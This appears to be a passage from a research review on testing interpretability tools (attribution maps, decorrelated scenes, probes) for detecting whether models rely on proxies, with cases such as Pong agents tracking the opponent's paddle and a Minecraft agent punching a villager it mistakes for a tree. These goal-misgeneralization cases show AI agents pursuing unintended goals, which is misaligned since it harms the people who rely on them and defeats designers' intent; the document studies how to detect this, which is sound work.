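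Comparing K-SSD with FAM-GT is the most useful way to measure discriminative power, because both measure how closely a map matches the signal. In the hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 for reliant networks and 0.56 for normal ones. For dogs they scored 0.71 and 0.76, so they picked out the tag slightly better in networks that did not rely on it. Integrated gradients had a wider gap in the hand X-rays, 0.67 against 0.46, but almost none for dogs, 0.79 against 0.77. These figures support the warning about false alarms, but they are averages, not rates.

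### Is a similarity of 0.37 high or low?

The conclusion about unknown signals depends on CCM and is less well supported. Adebayo and colleagues describe an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak visual similarity. By that standard, a CCM of 0.37 means that the reliant and normal networks produced rather different maps, even for images without the tag. They treat this result as a failure to reveal the tag, although the difference might seem to count in the maps' favour.

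The number cannot settle the question without a baseline. They trained five networks from different seeds in each condition and averaged the results, but did not report how similar the maps of two normal networks were. With $N_1, N_2, \dots$ for the normal networks, the missing quantity is

$$W = \text{average of } S\big(E_{N_i}(x),\, E_{N_k}(x)\big) \quad \text{for } i \neq k.$$

If $W$ were also 0.37, the difference between a reliant and a normal network would be no larger than the ordinary difference between two seeds. If $W$ were 0.70, reliance would have changed the maps a great deal. The published scores are compatible with either value of $W$.

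Other experiments suggest that differences between seeds can be large. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained two networks of the same design separately on the same chest X-rays and compared their maps. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the SSIM was 0.176 for collapsed lungs and 0.270 for pneumonia. Plain gradients and integrated gradients scored below 0.5 on both tasks. XRAI, which scores whole regions, reached 0.643 and 0.836. A CCM of 0.37 could easily come from ordinary variation between seeds, but the right baseline depends on the method and the task.

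The same problem affects attention weights, which show how heavily a text network draws on each word and which some researchers use as attribution scores. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) used eight retrained models to measure how much these weights normally vary. On one medical dataset, they varied so much between seeds that an earlier demonstration of very different weights became less impressive. Zhou and colleagues planted a signal in beer reviews by changing "a" and "the" to match the label. In one dataset, their first network concentrated its attention on the informative words, but this pattern disappeared when they trained ten more networks, all of which were over 97% accurate.

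*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) compared the effect of the seed with that of the training data, using thirteen coral samples. The features with the highest gradients overlapped no more than random choices when only the seed changed, and somewhat more when the seed stayed the same and the training samples changed. Such a small dataset is an extreme case, but it shows that an attribution can depend more on a network's starting weights than on its training data.

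SSIM may also be a poor measure for this purpose. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, calculated CCM for artificial maps made to behave perfectly and for maps of pure noise. A lower CCM is supposed to be better, but the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished a perfect tool from a useless one.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

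Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". Some received a warning that the classifier might use an irrelevant signal. They saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions:

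- SmoothGrad maps;
- TCAV scores, which measure how sensitive an answer is to a concept that the user supplies, such as floppy ears or the planted tag;
- a ranking of the training images that most influenced the answer.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Reliant, no warning | Normal, warning | Reliant, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
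| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the reliant classifiers, and only when given a warning. The researchers took this as evidence that the explanations did not help people detect an unknown signal.

The SmoothGrad maps may have conveyed some information, though not enough for people to reject a classifier. People who saw the maps gave reliant classifiers a median rating one point lower than they gave normal ones, while people who saw only predictions and received no warning gave both the same median rating. The influential images made people more cautious about both kinds of classifier, which does not help to tell them apart. Asking each participant which classifiers relied on a proxy would have given hit and false-alarm rates directly.

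### Replacing the human reader with a classifier

Cardozo and colleagues wanted to measure how much information an explanation contains, whether or not people can see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation which group the explained model belonged to. It learned from 70 models of each kind, and its accuracy on the remaining 60 models is the explainer divergence score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

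The idea comes from information theory. If the two groups are equally common, the lowest possible average loss of such a classifier, in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two groups produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never coincide. The classifiers were often not good enough to estimate this loss reliably, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

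They tested integrated gradients on simple pictures of flat shapes and of three-dimensional shapes. The planted signal was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. The table shows the scores for all images, and for images without the signal whose class was unconnected with it.

| Signal | Flat shapes, all | Flat shapes, unconnected | 3D shapes, all | 3D shapes, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
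| Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

An accuracy of 80% is useful evidence because, if errors are equally common in both groups, a single map raises the probability of the model it indicates from 50% to 80%. The maps of 3D shapes allowed almost perfect identification, even when they came from images without the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in those maps that revealed the reliance, but they did not test whether other people would.

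This result is compatible with the 200 participants' difficulties, since maps can contain information that people do not notice. It also shows that reliant and normal models can differ consistently even when the similarity score is unimpressive.

It is less clear whether the method detects *unknown* proxies, as the paper's title suggests it does. The second classifier learned from explanations of 140 models, each labeled by whether the model relied on the same signal used in the test. Someone looking for an unknown proxy would have no such examples.

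The second classifier may also have scored perfectly by detecting a general effect of training with an easy shortcut, rather than anything specific to the square or the stripe. The reliant models learned from images with the signal and the others from clean images, which may have led them to develop different features overall. A comparison group trained with the signal placed at random would help to rule this out.

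### Models that rely on the proxy to different degrees

Real models often combine a proxy with the intended feature, so some researchers vary the strength of the planted correlation. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added an artificial mark (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction) to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. They measured the share of the mark's pixels that were among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution.

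SHAP was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the lines. The researchers suggest that one of its image segments could easily cover the whole small tag. Attri-Net, a classifier that makes a map for each disease and calculates its answer from those maps, had the best balance of results. Guided backpropagation gave the mark similar scores whether or not the training data had contained it.

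Their choice of test images complicates that last finding. They kept only images in which adding the mark changed the network's answer, but expected an ideal method to ignore the mark if the network had trained without it. If the mark changes the answer, the network depends on it in that image, and a correct map should highlight it. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be accurate. The selection also removes the images that could best reveal false alarms, those in which the mark had no effect.

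Two other experiments test for a steady rise or fall in attribution. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a growing share of training images contained a patch that predicted "dog". Attribution to the patch rose with its prevalence, as did the number of patched ships the network classified as dogs. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses eleven levels of a planted shortcut, from 0% to 100%, and measures reliance by the difference between accuracy on clean images and on images with the shortcut. It then calculates how closely attribution to the images' real content follows this difference.

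A strong correlation over eleven levels would be encouraging, but it would not show how often the tool is right about a single model. Attribution could change steadily on average across the levels and still vary so much between seeds that a model with 20% prevalence looks like one with 60%.

### Ground truth from removing parts

Another approach is to check whether an attribution map is correct for one model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends a collection of computer-generated birds made from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. As in occlusion, the true importance of a part is the change in the model's output when the software removes it. But the training data include birds with missing parts, so removal does not create an unfamiliar kind of image. The team tested nine attribution methods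 across bird silhouettes, the outlines of those silhouettes as time series, and tables of numbers.

One of their measures adds up the overlap between the true and estimated shares of importance, where 1 is a perfect match. On silhouettes, the methods scored between 0.293 and 0.380. On time series, a method that hides random stretches of the data scored highest, at 0.522, while Kernel SHAP scored 0.007. On tables, plain gradients scored 0.980.

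The high score for gradients needs care. In the tables, each number $x_j$ has 100 steps, and its true importance $g_j$ is the change in output when it falls by one step:

$$g_j = f(x) - f\big(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01\big) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

This is almost the definition of a gradient, so gradients were bound to do well. Integrated gradients scored 0.642, but it compares the input with a reference of zero, so it measures something different.

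Removing one part at a time can also miss real reliance. For the game model $10\max(c, w)$, removing either the coin or the wall leaves the output at 10 because the other is still there. Each would have a true importance of 0, even though removing both would lower the output to 0.

The framework measures whether an explanation fits a particular model, not whether the method can tell two models apart. A method could be inaccurate in the same way for every model and still separate models that rely on the proxy from normal ones. The birds would suit a matched-model test, however. Researchers could make one part predict another in the training data, then check which part each model had learned to use.

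### Proxies that nobody thought of

An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag doesn't need an attribution map. They can add the tag to some images, remove it from others, and see whether the model's answers change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues identified their reliant networks. Zhou and colleagues point out that people turn to maps because they cannot foresee every artefact in a dataset. Most tests with planted proxies therefore measure how well a tool works when the proxy is already suspected, which is when people need the tool least.

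Attribution maps sometimes reveal unexpected proxies, such as the photographer's tag in the horse images. But one success does not show how often the method finds proxies, because nobody knows how many others it missed.

An unknown proxy is harder to find partly because an inspector may never see an image that contains it. If a tag appears in 1% of images and someone checks the maps for 50 images, there is a 61% chance that none of those images contains the tag. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map must explain the output for the class linked to the proxy, and someone who does not suspect the proxy may not choose that class.

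Checking more features also produces more false alarms. If a tool wrongly implicates each feature 10% of the time and its errors are independent, checking 20 features gives an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one suspected tag can make an open-ended search nearly useless without a second test to confirm each finding.

To measure performance on unknown proxies, one team could plant them while another audits the models without knowing what to look for. Some models should have no planted proxy, so that the test also measures false alarms. A classifier like that of Cardozo and colleagues could also be trained on models with a square or a stripe and then tested on models with noise. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each signal, so their scores do not show whether this would work.

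### From planted proxies to natural ones

Even among planted proxies, a tool that succeeded with one kind often did not succeed with another. For plain gradients, the match with the signal was 0.51 to 0.71 for tags but 0.13 to 0.29 for blur. SHAP found hospital tags much more easily than bright lines. A tag is easy to find on a map because it is small, has sharp edges and lies outside the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. Many natural proxies are spread over the image or overlap with the intended feature.

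For example, networks can often identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, but there is no single mark to highlight. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tested a network that detects fluid around the lungs. In 99.5% of its training images, the patient was either a woman with fluid or a man without it. They compared this network with two others, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to identify the patient's sex.

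The method divides each attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then removes the part of the suspect network's ranking that the balanced network's ranking can explain, does the same for the sex-detecting network's ranking, and correlates what is left of the two. A high correlation means the suspect network has shifted its attention towards the regions useful for identifying sex.

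The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, it fell towards zero while accuracy rose for the worst-affected group of patients. They report stable results across seeds. Their significance test probably overstates the certainty because it shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar attribution.

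This is better evidence about natural proxies than a tag pasted into a corner, but the proxy was only partly natural because the researchers chose the training images to create an almost perfect association, which would be unusual in a hospital's own records. The method also requires a record of every patient's sex and a balanced set of images for the comparison network, so an auditor could use it only for a proxy that someone had already identified.

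## Can changing the scene separate the intended feature from the proxy?

Matched models help to evaluate a tool, but someone with a single trained model needs to know which feature that model uses. The most direct way to find out is a decorrelated test, which breaks the link between the intended feature and the proxy to show which one the model follows. The experimenter moves, removes or replaces one feature, leaves the other alone, and records both the model's behaviour and its attribution scores.

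### Four scenes for two features

If each feature can be present or absent, a full test has four scenes. Suppose an agent has learned to go to a place where a coin lies beside a wall. The experimenter picks a spot in the level and counts how often the agent goes there when the spot has both objects, only the coin, only the wall, or neither. The scene with both objects checks that the agent can still play. The scene with neither gives the rate at which the agent reaches the spot by accident, which the experimenter subtracts from the other rates. The two remaining scenes separate the explanations:

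| Coin alone | Wall alone | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes there | Agent does not | The agent relies on the coin |
| Agent does not | Agent goes there | The agent relies on the wall |
| Agent goes there | Agent goes there | Either object is enough |
| Agent does not | Agent does not | The agent needs both, follows something else, or cannot cope with the new scene |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. The CoinRun agent ran past both the moved coin and the permeable wall because it had learned to move right, but the table only considers coins and walls.

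Making an attribution map in each scene also tests the map. If the agent goes to the coin with or without the wall, the coin's score should stay high in both scenes. If the behaviour changes but the map does not, or the reverse, the map is a poor guide to what drives the behaviour.

### How often researchers check their maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how researchers had used attribution maps to explain game-playing agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with additional or more direct evidence. For one, the evidence was more maps from further runs of the game. For the other two, researchers had altered the picture, for example by adding an object, and watched how the agent responded.

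Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

- A distortion changes pixels but not the state of the game. Examples are blurring a region or covering it with grey, as many attribution methods do.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state of the game but keeps the concept under study, as when the whole scene is a mirror image of the original.
- A fat-hand intervention changes the concept under study by accident along with everything else. Teleporting the player to a new position can do this.

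They recommend the second kind and ask researchers to write each claim in a form an experiment could refute: "These objects have high attribution, so the agent has learned this representation, which leads to this behaviour."

Their first example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In one attribution map, the tunnel was very bright. The researchers then mirrored the bricks alone and, in another version, the bricks, ball and paddle together. Both versions still had the tunnel, but neither kept the pattern of attribution around it. When the researchers shifted the bricks to one side, attribution to the tunnel weakened, and when they shifted them to the other, it strengthened.

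The bright patch therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general. But the experiment tracked only the maps. Testing whether the agent aims at tunnels would also require recording where it sends the ball after the tunnel has moved.

The second example does include behaviour. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright in the maps as the player's own character. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, but attribution to the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in attribution was only 0.04 to 0.27. So the agent did rely on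 the displayed score, as the maps had suggested, but the score's brightness in the maps was almost no help in predicting how badly each change would affect play.

In the third example, enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames mostly did not confirm this impression. One of the five enemies did show a clear correlation between distance and attribution in the expected direction (−0.275). When the researchers moved that enemy nearer or farther, the correlation was −0.028.

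### A paddle that follows the ball

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. The intended feature for a learning agent is the ball's position. But the game's code makes the computer opponent follow the ball, so the position of the opponent's paddle is a proxy for the ball's position.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how closely the height of the proxy, the opponent's paddle, tracks the height of the ball. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. The paddle even has an advantage over the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

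Attribution maps for trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, all of which a competent player might well watch. The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, although the ball was as visible as before.

A second version of the game keeps everything in view. The opponent moves normally while the ball is coming towards it, but stands still after returning the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build this version. The game's source code is not public, so the HackAtari software edits the console's memory while the game runs. When the ball is travelling towards the agent, the software keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height where it last touched the ball. The game stores the paddle's height in two places and ignores changes to one of them, so an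 experimenter has to check that an edit works.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests six kinds of agent, all trained on ordinary Pong, on both versions. Each score is the agent's points minus the opponent's.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
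| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily against a motionless opponent, which should be easier to beat. The exception, IMPALA, uses a different, more complex network, and its small drop is within the uncertainty of the scores. Agents trained on ordinary Pong therefore do not all learn to depend on the opponent's paddle.

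### Did the change merely confuse the agents?

An agent that has never seen Pong with only one paddle might fail just because the scene is unfamiliar. If so, hiding the opponent would make the agent play badly without showing what it had relied on.

The motionless opponent is better evidence because every object remains on the screen and the new game is no harder to learn. In the *HackAtari* experiments, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the motionless opponent, while agents trained against the motionless opponent scored 18.1. People's average score barely changed, from −13.7 to −12.2, but this comparison is weak because they were losing badly in both versions.

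Even so, the scores do not completely rule out confusion, because the agent is not used to seeing a motionless paddle with an approaching ball. Recording where the agent's paddle goes would help, since an agent that follows the opponent should move to the opponent's height and miss the ball there, while a confused agent could end up anywhere.

Blüml and colleagues argue more generally that simplified games are the right test. An agent that fails at a harder version may just lack the skill, but if it fails at a version that people find as easy or easier, they take this as a sign that it learned a shortcut. They had more than 120 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and a changed version. People scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the games. Most of the agents' scores fell sharply, and even IMPALA lost more than half of its score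 in 10 games.

The argument works well for Pong but less well for some of the other games. In Boxing, the change recoloured the agent's own character, and DQN's score fell from 92 to −2. An agent that can no longer find its character can't play, whatever its objective, so the drop is not evidence of what that objective was. In Kangaroo, the change removed the monkeys, and most agents scored close to zero because they did not climb to the baby kangaroo at the top. But punching monkeys had earned more reward in training than climbing, so these agents had learned what the reward favoured, not a proxy for it. PPO agents trained from the start on a version without monkeys or falling coconuts also scored zero. A change that makes a game simpler for a person does not necessarily make it simpler for this learning method, and a version that new agents can't learn is a poor test of agents trained on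 the original game.

### An agent with readable steps

Nobody had been looking for the problem in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues found it because they had built a different kind of agent, whose decisions pass through a concept bottleneck. This is a layer in which every number has a meaning that people chose beforehand. Their agent works in three steps:

1. An extractor turns the image into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour.
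2. A fixed set of functions calculates relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and an algorithm then converts it into a decision tree that a person can read.

When the researchers followed the tree's path for one moment in a game of Pong, they found that the choice of action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. This led them to examine how the opponent moves and then to hide the opponent. The bottleneck agent failed, just as the ordinary agents had.

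The remedy was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and train again. The new agents played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden, which shows that an agent does not need to see the opponent to win. They did no worse in the ordinary game, scoring 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for bottleneck agents that could use the opponent and 16.4 for agents with an ordinary network. Agents trained with extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either.

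This approach requires a lot of preparation. Someone has to supply an object extractor, and in these experiments the team used a nearly perfect one that reads positions from the console's memory. When they made it miss 5% of objects and report positions a few pixels off, performance suffered noticeably in only one of nine games. Someone must also choose the relations, and a list of objects does not describe the layout of a maze. A person also has to recognise that "distance between the paddles" is a proxy. Deleting a concept works only if no other concept on the list carries the same information.

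An agent can learn shortcuts even when its concepts are readable. Blüml and colleagues tested bottleneck agents on their 15 changed games, and the agents lost less than 30% of their score in nine. Recolouring objects barely affected their scores, but many changes to the rules of play caused large drops.

### Making two features compete

In a cue-conflict test, an experimenter puts the two features on different objects, rather than removing one, and lets the agent choose. In one such test, the maze agent that had learned to reach a yellow line mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line. This looked like a preference for colour over shape.

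Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original test. The software shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half of the time but gems only about a fifth. When the agent could not see the red line, the gem was the only object it could go to.

They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and a training run took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. They measured competence separately from preference, by counting steps. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random needed about 96. An agent heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

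They first trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. Most still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Nearly all remained competent, so the seed alone had changed what the agents pursued.

The explanation is that computers store an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either grid, and training gives it no reason to choose one over the other. If it uses the green grid and the background is black, it can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour. If the line is green instead, the same agent can see both objects, and may well go to the line and appear to prefer shape.

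When the researchers made agents choose between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly. Agents' choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

The researchers set out to compare colour and shape, but many of their agents used a feature that was neither in the ordinary sense. An attribution map that sums the three grids' scores at each position would highlight the yellow line whichever grid the agent used. Keeping the grids separate might show which one it used, but only if someone thought to compare them.

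Rare cases are even harder to catch. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a type occurs once in 500 agents, someone who trains five has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran cue-conflict tests on a much larger set of objects. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one such goal, and 96 learned two in sequence. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 mazes for each of 276 object pairs, which included colours and shapes the agents had never encountered.

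The choices were surprisingly orderly. The researchers gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, so that the chance of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ was

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross was the strongest feature. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second stage, even when the two goals had nothing in common. If the goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

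To explain these patterns, Brown and Young model training as a change in a few hidden values, one for each feature. Let $\phi_g$ list the features of the training goal, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others, and let $\phi'$ do the same for another object. A matrix $M$ describes how strongly the network picks up each feature and how far it confuses one with another. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on one goal, the model gives the other object the score

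$$s(\phi') = s_g\,\frac{\phi'^{\top} M \phi_g}{\phi_g^{\top} M \phi_g},$$

where $s_g$ is the score of the goal itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the network confuses no features and that $M$ has a weight of 4 for each shape and 1 for each colour. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has $4/5$ of the goal's score and a red ring has $1/5$. With $s_g = 5$, the agent would choose the blue cross over the red ring about 95% of the time. The weights in $M$ settle the matter, since the reward in training did not.

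The researchers fitted the model to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order has a small effect.

A designer could use such a model to decide which conflicts to test first. But fitting it required hundreds of trained agents and a world where every object combines known features. Each agent also had only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that a second agent with the same history could differ, although averages over many histories should be more reliable. The emphasis on shape may be specific to these mazes and this type of network.

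### Finding a separating scene when nobody knows the proxy

All of these tests start with two named features, so an experimenter who doesn't know the proxy must first guess it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using attribution maps as a source of guesses to test. A readable decision tree provided the guess in Pong.

General knowledge about how models fail can also suggest a scene. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied VPT, a 250-million-parameter agent that plays Minecraft, a building game, and starts by chopping down trees. Vision models often recognise objects by their usual surroundings, so the team looked for something the agent might mistake for a tree. They placed a brown-clothed villager under a canopy of leaves, where the trunk would be, and used invisible blocks to keep it there. In about 30% of runs, the agent punched the villager to death,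 which takes around 20 punches.

The attribution maps would not have given much warning. They passed the randomization tests, and they highlighted the tree while the agent chopped wood. From a distance, they were brighter over the leaves than over the trunk, which in hindsight was a clue. But when the agent faced both a real tree and the villager under leaves, the maps were slightly brighter over the real tree.

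The experiment does not show which part of the scene misled the agent. A four-scene test would also need a motionless villager in the open and a canopy above some other object. Each scene would need many runs, because VPT chooses its actions partly at random. The team once gave the agent some logs at the start and watched it pick them up in its inventory, drop them and go off to find trees. They needed more than 500 further runs to see this again.

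A computer can also search for separating scenes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a way to do this during training without naming the proxy. Its central quantity is regret, the reward an agent misses in a level $\theta$ compared with the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward under the intended objective. If an agent runs to the corner of a maze while the cheese is elsewhere, its regret in that level is high. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them to train on. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep supplying levels that expose this.

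Ordinary training lacks this property. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and an agent can earn at most 1 per level. An agent that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best result may well produce it. By contrast, the paper proves that an agent within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels.

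In practice, the methods only approximate this ideal. With ordinary training, agents in two of the three test environments pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels separated it from the intended objective. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the adversarial methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the two. The strongest version, which could edit levels and calculate the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 did so.

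The exact calculation is usually unavailable. A version that takes less computation estimates the best possible reward from the highest one the agent has ever earned in that level. In an environment with keys and chests, agents seldom earned a high reward in the separating levels by chance, so this estimate was too low and the adversary did not select them. The level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in that environment.

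### When the features cannot be pulled apart

The adversary can only find separating levels that the software can produce. If training starts without any, the method works only if the edits can create them, for example by moving the cheese. The method also needs a correct reward in those levels. A designer who has never considered what the agent should do when the coin isn't at the end of the level cannot score the agent's choice.

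Sometimes no one can produce a separating case before the system is in use. If the designers can name the proxy and the system works without it, they can remove it from the input, as the bottleneck agents did with the opponent's paddle. They can also have the agent detect unfamiliar situations and ask a person what to do. The test then happens during deployment, where each question takes a person's time and the agent may not notice that a situation is new.

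Without either of these, the evidence supports only a claim about the pair, for example that the agent goes to places with a coin beside a wall. If the two features also stay together everywhere the agent will work, this weaker claim is enough to predict its behaviour. The risk is assuming they will stay together because they always did in training.

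## Do methods that read internal activations do better?

Sometimes nobody can build a scene that separates the intended feature from the proxy. A network might still represent the two separately, and then its activations (the numbers its layers compute for each input) could show which one it uses. Researchers have tried this mostly on language models, mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen concept from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary.

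### Two perfect probes, only one of them right

People usually judge a probe by how accurately it predicts its concept in new texts. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line proof that accuracy is not enough. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let $N$ be the same for the food. Compare the scores

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

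With $\alpha = 0.7$, $s_2$ is 1 or 1.7 when the service was good and 0 or 0.7 when it was bad. Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUC of 1. But if only the opinion of the food changes, $s_1$ stays the same and $s_2$ changes by 0.7.

This holds for any mixture of reviews, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would not detect $s_2$, even with a decorrelated set of test reviews. Detecting it requires changing the food in a review and checking how the score responds.

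Real scores are noisy, and noise can make the wrong score look better. Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and food and service agree in 90% of reviews. The AUC is about 0.991 for $s_1$ and 0.996 for $s_2$, because the food usually indicates the right answer. On the reviews where food and service disagree, the AUC of $s_1$ is still 0.991, but the AUC of $s_2$ falls to 0.760.

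Psychological questionnaires can have the same problem. A questionnaire about anxiety may give higher scores to depressed people simply because the two conditions often occur together. But among equally anxious people, the score should not depend on how depressed they are. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske called evidence that a score meets this standard discriminant, and distinguished it from convergent evidence, which shows that a score responds to what it should measure. Klein applies the same standard to probes.

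### Changing only the proxy

Klein trained probes on the activations of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four pairs of an intended concept and a proxy. For each pair and model, Klein trained 70 standard probes, varying the layer they read and the fitting method. The concept and the proxy agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts.

The next step was to edit test texts so that only the proxy changed. Crowd workers had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. A language model wrote the others, for example by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Two language models checked every edit, and Klein kept those that both accepted, which ranged from 41% of the food edits to 93% of the gender edits. The measure of sensitivity to the proxy is

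$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean change in the score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{gap between the mean scores of the two classes of } T}.$$

A value of 1 means that changing the proxy moves the score as much as changing the intended concept would. The probes were trained on texts with 90% agreement, and the table shows the range of values among those whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best one's.

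| Intended concept | Proxy | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For some of the service probes, rewriting only the sentence about food moved the score most of the way from "bad service" to "good service" or back. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had a median effect of only 0.01 to 0.06. The most accurate service probes also responded fully to changes in service (0.84 to 1.19), so they would all have passed a check for convergent evidence alone. Small differences in accuracy did not help identify the probes that were sensitive to the proxy, since the rank correlation between AUC and this sensitivity ranged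 from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings.

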